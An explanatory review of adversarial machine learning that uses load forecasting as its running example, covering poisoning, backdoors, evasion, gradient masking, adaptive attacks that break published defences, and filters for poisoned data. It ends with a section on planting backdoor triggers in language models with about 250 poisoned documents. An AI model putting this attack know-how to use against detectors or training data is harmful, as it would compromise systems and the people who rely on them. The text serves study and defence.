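# Defences against manipulated data in machine learning, during training and at prediction time

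## What can an attacker change, and what can a defence promise?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on programs that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the field to 2004, when researchers got spam past email filters by making a few careful changes that left the text easy to read. Interest grew quickly after 2014, when another group showed that changes too faint to see could make a neural network misclassify a photograph. The field's vocabulary developed piecemeal, and different communities still use the same word for different things. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) tried to standardise the terms in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March of that year.

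### How a forecaster learns, and where false data gets in

An electricity utility that has to decide today which power stations to run tomorrow needs a forecast of the load, the total power its customers will draw. The forecaster is a formula with many adjustable constants, called parameters. It takes recent meter readings, temperatures, the hour and the day of the week (together, the history window) and predicts the loads for the next few hours.

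With arbitrary parameters the forecasts are worthless. Training fixes that by means of the archive. For any hour of last year the utility already knows what load followed, so a computer can run the formula on the data up to that hour, compare the output with the loads that really came next (the target window) and record the size of the miss. The average miss over the archive is the loss. For a forecast of one future load, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, write the task as

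$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left| f_\theta(x_t) - y_t \right|$$

where $x_t$ is the history up to time $t$, $y_t$ the load that followed, $\theta$ the parameters and $T$ the number of examples. If the formula gives 510 and 530 megawatts for two hours in which the true loads were 500 and 545, the misses are 10 and 15 and the loss is 12.5. This particular loss is the mean absolute error, or MAE. The computer shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats until the loss stops falling. After that the parameters stay fixed, and the utility applies the formula to each day's new readings.

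No step in this procedure checks whether the readings are true. Training fits the formula to whatever numbers are in the archive, and prediction applies it to whatever numbers arrive. False data can therefore enter through the archive, before or during training, or through the live feed, once the model is in use. NIST calls these the training and deployment stages.

The two are less separate in forecasting than in, say, image recognition, where a person usually attaches the correct answer to each picture. A forecaster's correct answers come from the series itself. As Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, point out, the target of one window is part of the history of later windows. With a 24-hour history and a 24-hour target, a single false meter reading ends up in 48 training windows, in half of them as evidence and in the other half as part of the answer.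 (A false reading that arrives live today can also end up in next month's training data.)

### Poisoning, backdoors and evasion

**Poisoning** means manipulating the training data so that the trained model makes errors. Somebody with access to the utility's archive, or to the meters that fill it, might lower every reading from past heatwaves by a tenth. The forecaster would then underestimate demand on hot days. *Data Poisoning*, a 2024 paper on threats to power grids, describes a similar experiment in which Liang and colleagues altered the training loads, the temperatures, or both. Load forecasting was vulnerable in all three cases, even with detectors in place. Poisoning is harder outside the laboratory because the attacker needs some access to the training process, but it does happen. Vassilev and colleagues list a campaign around 2016 in which attackers sent millions of emails to try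 to corrupt Gmail's spam filter.

A **backdoor** is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the **trigger**. Suppose an attacker inserts a zigzag across three consecutive readings at fifty places in one substation's archive, and each time rewrites the following hours to show a steep fall in load. The forecaster learns that the zigzag comes before a fall. On ordinary days its forecasts are as good as ever, so a check against ordinary data will probably find nothing wrong. Later, on a day of their choosing, the attacker makes the meter report the zigzag, and the forecast drops. The attacker must be able to alter both the archive and the live data, and according to NIST's taxonomy, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature with that requirement.

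In **evasion**, the attacker changes an input at prediction time so that a trained model errs, without altering the archive or the parameters. An input altered in this way, slightly and within a stated limit, is an **adversarial example**. Chen and colleagues attacked load forecasters by changing only the temperatures. Utilities mostly get these from outside weather services, so they are easier to tamper with than the utility's own systems. Changes of a few degrees pushed the forecast well up or down. In their simulations of a power system, the bad forecasts raised operating costs and could lead to load shedding, which means cutting off power to some customers. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) describes the same weak point in plans for restoring power after an outage.

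An attack can make a forecast worse and still do limited harm. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, attacked the electricity price forecasts that factories use to move production into cheap hours. When the changes were small enough to be hard for a person to notice, the factories kept about 90% of the financial advantage of shifting production.

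### Safe from whom?

We can't judge whether the utility's forecaster is safe until we specify what the attacker wants, knows and can change. This specification is called the **threat model**. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat it as part of the defence in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of security is usually either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

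An attacker may want to make the forecast wrong in any direction, or to produce a particular wrong forecast. Kortmann and Cramer tried both. For the second, their target was the model's own price forecast for the day, flipped around its mean and stretched threefold, in the hope that factories would buy power when it was actually expensive. They call this a targeted attack, which is common usage, but NIST uses "targeted poisoning" for poisoning that spoils the predictions on a few chosen inputs, whatever the wrong answers are. Biggio and Roli warned about this confusion in 2017, and it helps to check which sense a paper uses.

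An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the system (training data, model design, parameters), to black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing about its internals and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. These labels are also used inconsistently, so a list of what the attacker knows is more informative than the label. Chen and colleagues describe their attacker as black-box, but it knows which family of model the utility uses and, in one version, has a substitute set of training data. Biggio and Roli would call that version "gray-box".

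Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a standing rule in security engineering, a defence should hold up even when the attacker knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues apply this to machine learning and allow the defender to keep secret only what is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the model. Fresh random noise at every prediction would qualify, but a fixed secret number added to every forecast would not, because an attacker who can work out the forecast without it can find the number by subtraction. The real test of a defence is whether it survives adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face.

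That leaves capability, meaning what the attacker can change. In the utility's case, the attacker might be able to alter one meter or all of them, and the archive, the live feed, or both. Obioma and colleagues give an unusually full account of capability for their forecasting backdoors. Their attacker knows the clean series, may rewrite limited stretches of selected channels (a channel is one variable in the series, such as one meter), and may train a private copy of the victim's model to practise on. The attacker may also present the trigger later, but may not interfere with training or otherwise change anything after handing over the data.

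They also specify that the defender has the suspect series and its basic timing, but no clean data to compare it against. This assumption is stricter than usual. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) call access to a trusted clean dataset a standard assumption in the literature. A utility whose only archive is suspect cannot use a defence that needs such a dataset.

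### Putting a number on the attacker

No forecaster can withstand an attacker who can replace every reading with any value. Defences therefore assume a **perturbation budget**, the largest change the threat model allows. For attacks on inputs, the usual measure of a change's size is a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into one number.

If the true readings are 500, 520 and 540 megawatts and the attacker reports 503, 516 and 540, the changes are 3, −4 and 0 megawatts.

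- The $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary straight-line distance: $\sqrt{3^2 + (-4)^2 + 0^2} = 5$.
- The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest single change, ignoring its sign: 4.

A defence that holds "up to 5" under the $\ell_\infty$ norm is not comparable with one that holds "up to 5" under the $\ell_2$ norm. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4 lets the attacker move all three readings by 4 at once, a change with an $\ell_2$ norm of about 6.9. An $\ell_2$ budget of 5 rules out that change but allows a change of 5 to a single reading, which the $\ell_\infty$ budget would not. The gap widens with 24 hourly readings, where a change of 4 megawatts to each has an $\ell_2$ norm of 19.6. The meaning of a budget also depends on the units. Chen and colleagues rescale every input to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.05 means a twentieth of the variable's whole range.

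For poisoning, the usual budget is the number of altered records or their share of the total. Abad and colleagues write the share as $M/N$, with $M$ altered records out of $N$. In forecasting, this share depends on whether a record means a single reading or a training window. A year of hourly data has 8,760 readings, and 1% of that is about 88. If an attacker spaces 88 false readings at least two days apart, and each falls into 48 windows as above, they affect 4,224 of the year's 8,713 training windows, or nearly half.

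Norm budgets are convenient, but they match real threats poorly, as Carlini and colleagues admit. A norm measures the size of a change, not its plausibility. Kortmann and Cramer's method added solar generation at night, which they had to remove from their attacks because anyone looking at the data would have spotted it. They also found that the cost to a factory depended on the direction of the false changes, not only their size. The argument for keeping norms is that a model which fails against small changes within a norm budget will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too. Failing such a test is therefore strong evidence that a model is weak, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is safe.

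### Two kinds of promise

Fix the threat model and the budget $\varepsilon$. The quantity a defender cares about is the worst loss the attacker can cause,

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big),$$

where $\delta$ is the list of changes to the input $x$ and $\ell$ is the loss on that one prediction. For most models nobody can compute this maximum exactly. Random trials are a poor substitute: Carlini and colleagues work out that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

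An **empirical defence** is one that has withstood the attacks people have tried on it. Each attack finds one bad $\delta$, which shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but a better attack may later find a worse one. For classifiers, researchers usually report both clean accuracy, the share of correct predictions on untouched inputs, and robust accuracy, the share on attacked inputs. Robust accuracy always depends on the attacks used in the test.

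A **certificate** bounds the maximum from above. It is a proof that one prediction cannot change under any manipulation within a stated budget, including manipulations nobody has thought of yet. A numerical forecast will nearly always move a little, so its certificate instead proves that it stays within a given interval. The certified radius is the size of input change up to which the proof holds. Certificates also exist for poisoning, where the budget is the number of altered records.

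A certificate covers only the changes it specifies. If it allows for changes of up to 4 megawatts per reading, it gives no guarantee against an attacker who changes one reading by 40 megawatts. A certificate for live inputs doesn't cover a poisoned archive. It also guarantees only that the prediction holds steady under the covered changes, so a forecast that was wrong to begin with will stay wrong.

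Vassilev and colleagues judge that many advances in defence are "empirical and limited in nature", used because they seem to work rather than because they have been proved secure. Against evasion, they say three approaches have held up: training on attacked inputs, averaging predictions over noisy copies of the input, and formally verifying the model. All three reduce accuracy, increase computing time, or do both. They consider poisoning aimed at a few chosen predictions notoriously hard to stop, and most backdoor defences were built for image classifiers and fixed triggers. When NIST announced an earlier edition of the taxonomy, it said more bluntly that developers had no foolproof defence available.

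Defences also differ in when they act, which determines what is available to the defender. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) sorts them into five stages. The table below covers four of these and omits the stage concerned with tampering with the parameters of a model stored on a device, because that involves no false data. Research effort is very uneven across the stages. Of the backdoor defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% act after training, 33% during it and fewer than 5% before it.

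| When the defence acts | What the defender works with | Typical methods | Mainly against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | The training data | Finding suspicious records, then removing or correcting them | Poisoning, including backdoors |
| During training | The data and the whole training procedure | Limiting the influence of any few records; training on attacked inputs | Poisoning; evasion |
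| After training | The finished model, sometimes with a little clean data | Testing the model for a backdoor; pruning or retraining to remove it | Backdoors |
| At prediction | The incoming input, usually with the model | Detecting or cleaning altered inputs; averaging over noisy copies | Evasion; triggers |

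## How can one tell whether a defence works?

Testing an empirical defence means attacking it, and the result depends heavily on how well the tester does so. Suppose the utility's engineers worry about small false changes to the live readings. They round every reading to the nearest 10 megawatts before it reaches the forecaster, hoping that small changes will disappear in the rounding. They then run a standard attack, which fails on every input even though the forecaster is no safer than before.

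### Why rounding passes the test

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per input, that gives how fast the loss rises as that input rises. PGD moves every reading a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any reading that has left the budget, and repeats this perhaps a hundred times:

$$x_{i+1} = \text{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i, y))\big)$$

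Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\text{sign}$ keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, and $\text{Proj}$ pulls the inputs back into the allowed set. Unlike training, this procedure keeps the parameters fixed and changes the inputs to increase the loss.

With rounding added, readings of 523 and 523.01 both become 520. The tiny change has no effect on the forecast, so the gradient for that reading is zero. The same is true of almost any reading, so PGD computes only zeros and never leaves its starting point.

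An attacker who may change each reading by up to 4 megawatts can still do harm. If the meter reports 526 instead of 523, the forecaster receives 530 instead of 520, so rounding has turned a change of 3 into a change of 10. Other readings are unaffected (520 stays 520 whatever the attacker does within the limit). These two effects roughly cancel for a very simple forecaster that predicts the average of the last 24 readings. Without rounding, the attacker adds 4 to every reading and the forecast rises by 4. With rounding, the attacker can raise only readings that lie 1 to 5 megawatts above a multiple of ten to the next level. That is about four readings in ten, and each one gains 10, so the forecast again rises by about 4. On average, rounding has given this forecaster no protection, although it has disabled the standard attack.

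This is **gradient masking**, in which the defence removes the signal that attack algorithms follow but leaves the model's weaknesses in place. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design. Randomness can have the same effect as rounding, because a gradient computed for one random draw is a poor guide to the next. A very long chain of computation can also have this effect, because the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large.

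To get past the rounding, the attacker runs the real system, rounding included, to compute the forecast, but leaves the rounding out when taking the gradient. A rounded reading is close to the original, so the forecaster's gradient without rounding is accurate enough to guide the attack. For randomised defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. Both are adaptive attacks. Athalye and colleagues require that the attacker design such an attack after the defence is completely specified, and that only the threat model limit the attacker. If the defenders then patch the defence, the attacker can study the patch too.

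Thermometer encoding is a defence that uses coarse brightness levels. It replaces each brightness value in an image with a row of ones and zeros, like the column in a thermometer. Its inventors reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. An adaptive attack reduced that to 0%. When the inventors also trained the model on attacked inputs, they reported 80%, which the adaptive attack reduced to 30%. The same kind of training without the encoding keeps 47%, so the encoding made the model less robust.

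The inventors' own results contained a warning. Adversarial images made on a different model had cut accuracy to 67%, whereas their white-box attack got it down only to 80%. An attacker who knows everything can do whatever an ignorant attacker can, so a white-box attack that does worse must be a bad attack. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of masking:

- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
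- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.
- Even with an unlimited budget, the attack sometimes fails.

The engineers could have caught their mistake with the first of these checks. Random changes of up to 4 megawatts would have moved the forecast, even though PGD could not move it at all.

### What re-testing found

Much of this field's history consists of researchers breaking published defences. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Six did much worse than their inventors believed, even when the attacker did not know a detector existed, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original tests had. Against an attacker who knew the detector, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped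 only on simple images.

Two detection methods used a neural network trained to distinguish attacked images of handwritten digits from clean ones, and it caught about 98% of new attacks. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the classifier and detector together, searching for images that the classifier would get wrong and the detector would not flag. They succeeded every time, with changes to the images only 10 to 13% larger than those needed to fool the classifier alone.

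One detector nearly fooled them. It ran each image through the network some 30 times with random parts switched off, and raised an alarm if the answers disagreed. Their first adaptive attack did badly, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. It would have been easy to stop there and call the defence a partial success. Instead they looked into why the attack had failed, found that they had given it a loss that was hard to optimise, and wrote a new one that had to fool many randomised copies of the network at once. The new attack worked 98% of the time. (This was still the best of the ten detectors. On CIFAR-10 it forced the attacker to make changes five times as large, though people still couldn't see them.)

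*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes successful attacks on several combinations of defences. These combinations were not much stronger than the individual defences in them.

The next year Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers argued that their method withstood a white-box attacker, but none proved it. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Six of these failed completely and one failed partly. One team had resized and padded each image at random, and had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible". An attack that averaged the gradient over random draws reduced this defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. The two defences that performed as claimed both trained the model on attacked inputs.

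The share of new defences whose authors tested them with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) still describes attacks that substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen newer defences it examined. The attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. Many of the original authors had reused an attack tailored to an older defence without asking what the new one required.

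In one case, Tramèr and colleagues thought a defence's developers "seemed to have done everything right". The defence had a classifier for ten classes and a detector for each class. If the classifier labelled an image "dog", the dog detector also had to accept it, or the system rejected the image. The developers' adaptive attack fooled the classifier and then tried to raise the scores of all nine wrong-class detectors. But only the detector for the classifier's chosen class matters, and trying to raise the other eight scores uses up the attack's budget. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class, attacked the classifier and that class's detector, and repeated this for each wrong class. With the detectors set to reject 5% of clean images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

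They can't rule out that a better attack would bring accuracy below 11%. But using twice as many steps and ten fresh starts lowered it by only one more point, which they take as a sign that little more was to be gained. They also say that some of the thirteen ideas may have merit, though the original papers lacked good evidence for it.

Researchers in neighbouring fields still make the same mistake. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that they kept using fixed attacks to test defences against the reconstruction of training data. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past all twelve language-model defences they re-tested, although *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that a few designs still offer protection.

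### Can a machine run the test?

Badly chosen attack settings caused many of the failed tests. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings to tune.

Two of the four are improved versions of PGD. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, while these halve the step when progress stalls and go back to the best point found so far. One of them also fixes a problem with the usual loss for classifiers. A classifier computes a score $z$ for each class and picks the highest. If somebody multiplies all the scores by 1,000, every answer stays the same, but the model becomes so confident that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. This is masking by accident. Croce and Hein's alternative is

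$$-\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction alike, so the loss doesn't change. The other two attacks already existed. One of them, Square Attack, uses no gradients at all, which makes it useful against masking.

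Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack was a big improvement because it made results from different papers comparable and kept careless or optimistic testers from choosing a weak attack.

But AutoAttack is a fixed test, and Croce and Hein themselves call it a minimum for new defences. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey by an independent researcher, mentions a later attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. AutoAttack also tests only classifiers, and only against changes within a norm budget. The utility's forecaster has no class scores for the attacks' losses to compare, so its engineers would have to rewrite those losses. AutoAttack does not test for poisoning either.

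AI agents can now automate some adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate them, because each defence needs its own attack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the description and code of a defence and had them write a program that produces adversarial images against it. Their strongest ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real-world defences and 87% of a set of exercises.

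The exercises are 24 defences from a Google self-study course, rewritten to make the code easy to read. The real-world set is researchers' own code. In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe narrowing about 612,000 papers to 211 varied defences with public code. They could get only 46 of these to work, which gave them 51 implementations. They caution that an agent's success against one of these implementations does not prove that the original defence is broken, since they may have simplified it or chosen poor settings.

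Scores on the exercises were a poor guide to ability on real code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the exercises and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 79%, but they broke only 13% and 30% of the real defences. There seems to be no published 2026 score on this benchmark. Both models are now well behind the best available, so 37% probably understates what agents can do today. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents working without human help devised algorithms for attacking language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, though the agents did much worse without a library of earlier methods to build on. It now makes sense for defenders to try an agent as an additional attacker, but an agent's failure to break a defence is still weak evidence that the defence is sound.

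### Why poisoning defences are harder to test

Evasion is cheap to test because the model stays fixed. In a poisoning test the model changes with every attempt. If $D'$ is an altered archive within the budget, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{D'} \; \ell\big(f_{\theta(D')}(x),\, y\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(D') = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta; D')$$

In the second part, the parameters $\theta(D')$ come from training on the altered archive, with $L$ as the training loss. To learn exactly what one altered archive does, the tester has to train a forecaster on it. A hundred steps of PGD against a live input may take a second, but if training takes two hours, a hundred steps against the archive take more than eight days. Testers are therefore tempted to reuse a published attack unchanged, which is what made so many evasion defences look better than they were. Nasr and colleagues note that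 later attacks have broken published poisoning and backdoor defences as well.

Results also depend heavily on the set-up, so a defence that works with one dataset, model and share of poisoned records may fail with another. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found that poisoning and backdoor attacks were highly sensitive to the set-up, and that some did not carry over to realistic settings. An apparently successful defence is therefore hard to interpret, because the attack might have failed anyway. Abad and colleagues re-ran published backdoor defences with the default settings in their official code. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, even modest poisoning badly weakened many of them. In forecasting, it is also hard to decide what counts as a successful attack, since a forecast is rarely just right or wrong.

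Suppose a tester runs 300 independent trials of an attack and all of them fail. If the attack's true success rate were $p$, the chance of no successes would be $(1-p)^{300}$. For $p = 1\%$ that is $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$, or just under 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%.

That bound applies only to the attack the tester tried. Three hundred runs of PGD against the rounding defence would produce no successes, and the tester could correctly conclude that PGD almost never works against it. But they would learn nothing about the attacker who reports 526 instead of 523. For poisoning, 300 independent trials mean 300 trainings, which take 25 days at two hours each. If the attack failed in all of only ten trainings, its success rate could still be as high as 26%. Testing one poisoned model on 300 inputs can't replace 300 trainings, because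 all the results depend on the same training run.

### What a credible evaluation reports

Nobody can test a defence against every attack, but a report on the defence can make it much easier to judge how thoroughly it was tested. The report should include at least the following.

- A threat model precise enough for somebody else to test, with the budget, the norm and what the attacker knows. It should not cap the attacker's computing time at some convenient level. As Athalye and colleagues point out, a defence is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.
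- An adaptive attack, with its code, and the checks for masking. If the authors try several attacks, they should count an input as safe only when all of them fail. If one attack fools the model on 30 inputs out of 100 and another on a different 30, robust accuracy is 40%, not 70%.
- The same attacks on an undefended model, and on the best simple alternative. Tramèr and colleagues tested a defence that hides random pixels and then reconstructs the image. Combined with training on attacked inputs, it had 32% robust accuracy, while that training alone gave over 40%.
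- False alarms, if the defence rejects or flags inputs. Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting the share of attacks caught when 1% of clean inputs set off an alarm. Even that may be too many in practice: a utility with 1,000 meters reporting hourly would get 240 false alarms a day.
- Results from repeated runs, with their spread. For a randomised defence this means new random draws, and for a poisoning defence it means training again from scratch. An attack that succeeds 2% of the time against one trained model and 58% against another is a different finding from a steady 30%, though the average is the same.

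## Can poisoned data be found before training?

The obvious defence against poisoned data is to find and delete it before training. A filter scores every training record by how suspicious it looks, deletes the records with the highest scores and passes the rest to the usual training procedure. Filters differ mainly in how they score suspicion, and each relies on an assumption about what the attacker's records look like.

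### Removing records that lie far from the rest

Suppose an email provider wants to train a spam detector. It counts how often each word occurs in an email, which turns the email into a list of numbers, or a point in a space with one dimension per word. Somebody has already labelled each email as spam or ordinary mail. The simplest filter for poisoned data works as follows.

1. Average all the spam emails to find the centre of that class, and do the same for ordinary mail.
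2. Measure how far each email lies from the centre of its own class.
3. Delete the furthest emails in each class, perhaps 5% of them.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, call this the sphere defence. Their slab defence measures distance only along the line joining the two centres, the direction that best separates the classes. If $\mu_y$ is the centre of a record's own class and $\mu_{-y}$ the centre of the other, the two filters keep a record $x$ when

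$$\|x-\mu_y\|_2 \le r_y \qquad \text{and} \qquad |\langle x-\mu_y,\; \mu_y-\mu_{-y}\rangle| \le s_y$$

respectively, where $r_y$ and $s_y$ are the cut-offs.

Both filters rely on the assumption that only unusual records can distort the model. They also need accurate centres, which the defender has to compute from data that may be poisoned. Suppose 100 clean records are centred on zero, and an attacker adds 30 records that all lie 10 units out in the same direction. The average moves to 300/130, or about 2.3. A filter that deletes records more than 8 units from the centre would remove all 30 if it used the true centre, but it removes none of them if it uses the shifted one, because they are only 7.7 units away. It also deletes clean records more than 5.7 units out on the other side.

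Steinhardt and colleagues measured this effect on images of handwritten ones and sevens. When the filter used the true centres, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, even with 30% poisoned data added. When it computed the centres from the poisoned data, the error reached 40%, though this filter still worked with 5% poisoned data or less. On film reviews from the website IMDB, even using the true centres didn't help much, and 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%.

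They blame the large number of features in the reviews, many of them irrelevant, which give an attacker more room. Part of the reason is geometric. If a record has 10,000 independent features that each vary by about one unit, a typical clean record lies about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ units from the centre. Clean records lie in many different directions, so their deviations cancel out in the average. But if 3% of the data are poisoned records that all lie 100 units out in the same direction, they move the average by 3 units, although none of them is further out than a typical clean record.

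### Looking for a shared direction

Those records would be easy to spot if we knew which direction to look in. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, describe a way to find that direction when the poison plants a backdoor in an image classifier. The method worked on the features that a neural network computes in its later layers, but not on the raw images, which vary too much. Training tends to amplify the trigger because it strongly predicts the attacker's chosen label. The procedure has six steps.

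1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, run every record through the network and save its features $R(x_i)$.
3. Subtract the class average $\hat R$ from each, so that the features are centred on zero.
4. Find the direction $v$ along which the centred features vary most. Mathematicians call it the top singular vector.
5. Score each record by its squared projection onto that direction, $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$.
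6. Delete the records with the highest scores and train again from scratch.

In a small example, four clean records have features (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a poisoned one has (5, 5). The average is (1, 1), so the centred features are (0, −1), (−2, −1), (−1, 0), (−1, −2) and (4, 4). These vary most along the diagonal, which is the direction $v$. Each record's score is the square of its component along $v$, which gives 0.5, 4.5, 0.5 and 4.5 for the clean records and 32 for the poisoned one. A distance filter would also catch this poisoned record, but the difference between the two methods matters with real networks. Tran and colleagues found that clean and poisoned images overlapped substantially when compared only by the overall size of their features, but separated clearly along $v$.

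They also prove that the separation is nearly perfect when the two groups' averages are far enough apart. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned, and neither group has a standard deviation above $\sigma$ in any direction, a distance of $\sigma\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}$ is enough. The proof requires a larger distance when the poison is rarer, about $11\sigma$ for a share of 5% and about $24\sigma$ for 1%.

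Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small coloured mark to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images. Before filtering, the networks usually gave the attacker's label to around 90% or more of the test images with the mark. After one round of filtering and retraining, that share was typically within a percentage point of the share for a network trained on clean data. In the worst case they list, 57 of the 250 poisoned images remained after filtering, but the attack's success rate still fell from 74% to 2%.

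The defender needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned records, and deletes one and a half times that many from every class. To remove 250 poisoned images, the procedure deletes 375 from each of ten classes, or 3,750 in total. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. A utility that has recorded only a few heatwaves would find it harder to do without its unusual records.

The method depends on the assumption that the trigger gives poisoned records a consistent feature, so that they align with one another more than with clean records, as *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains. In *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed that this assumption held for a varied set of published attacks. They then designed attacks that violated it, and the defences that relied on it performed badly. The method is still in use, and *Optimizing Spectral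 Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that process program code.

### Poison that looks ordinary

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, make the broader objection that an attacker can choose the poison with the filter in mind. They tested five filters: the sphere and slab defences, one that deletes records far from their nearest neighbours, one that deletes records the trained model fits badly, and one that deletes records outside the few directions that account for most of the data. Each filter deleted 5% of every class. Every older attack they tried failed against these filters. They then searched for the records that would do the most damage while still passing the filters. With 3% poisoned data, the error of a spam detector rose from 3% to 24%, and the error on the IMDB reviews from 12% to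 29%.

Poisoned records that lie close together are one another's nearest neighbours, so none of them looks isolated. A model trained on the poison may fit it well, so looking for records that the model fits poorly is not reliable either. Koh and colleagues note that anomaly detectors suit faults that arise independently, such as noise, whereas an attacker can coordinate all the false records.

The attacker in these tests had big advantages, including knowledge of the clean data, the test data and the training procedure. All the models were simple linear classifiers. When the defender trained in a way the attacker had not expected, the filter based on poor fit limited the damage considerably. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, though, a defence shouldn't depend on the attacker not knowing how the defender trains the model.

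Koh and colleagues doubt that a better anomaly detector would solve the problem. For many kinds of data, an attacker could distort the averages even if the defender had a perfect description of what is normal. For example, a hundred false records, each a believable reading for a mild winter day, could together make the winter look milder than it was.

Some defenders collect a small set of trusted data and judge everything else against it. One such defence, Reject on Negative Impact, trains a model on the trusted data, trains it again with one new record added, and rejects the record if the model changes too much. At two hours per training, checking the utility's 8,713 windows this way would take about two years. Faster versions measure each record's distance to the trusted ones. But a genuine record also looks suspicious if the trusted set lacks records of its kind, and a defender who can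 collect plenty of trusted data could simply train on that.

Another answer is to use the time at which each record arrived, on the theory that an attack will affect only short stretches of a long archive. Some defenders have given up on finding every bad record and instead limit what the undetected ones can do, as trimmed regression does by fitting only the records that agree best with the model. (Filters for time series have problems of their own, because neighbouring windows share readings.)

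### How little poison a language model needs

A language model first trains on a huge collection of text, mostly from the web, that nobody can read in full. Developers follow this stage, called pretraining, with training on smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples. Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned pretraining text an attacker needs as a share of the total, which suggested that bigger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

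In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (October 2025) found that planting a backdoor took about the same number of poisoned documents whatever the model's size. They trained 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on text that contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

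In these runs, the model produced gibberish after a trigger phrase, a harmless behaviour that is easy to measure. In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered most for a model that switched from English to German, and for one that learned during later training to comply with harmful requests. But *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured another kind of damage, the general loss of quality in poisoned models, and found that it grew with the poisoned share of the text.

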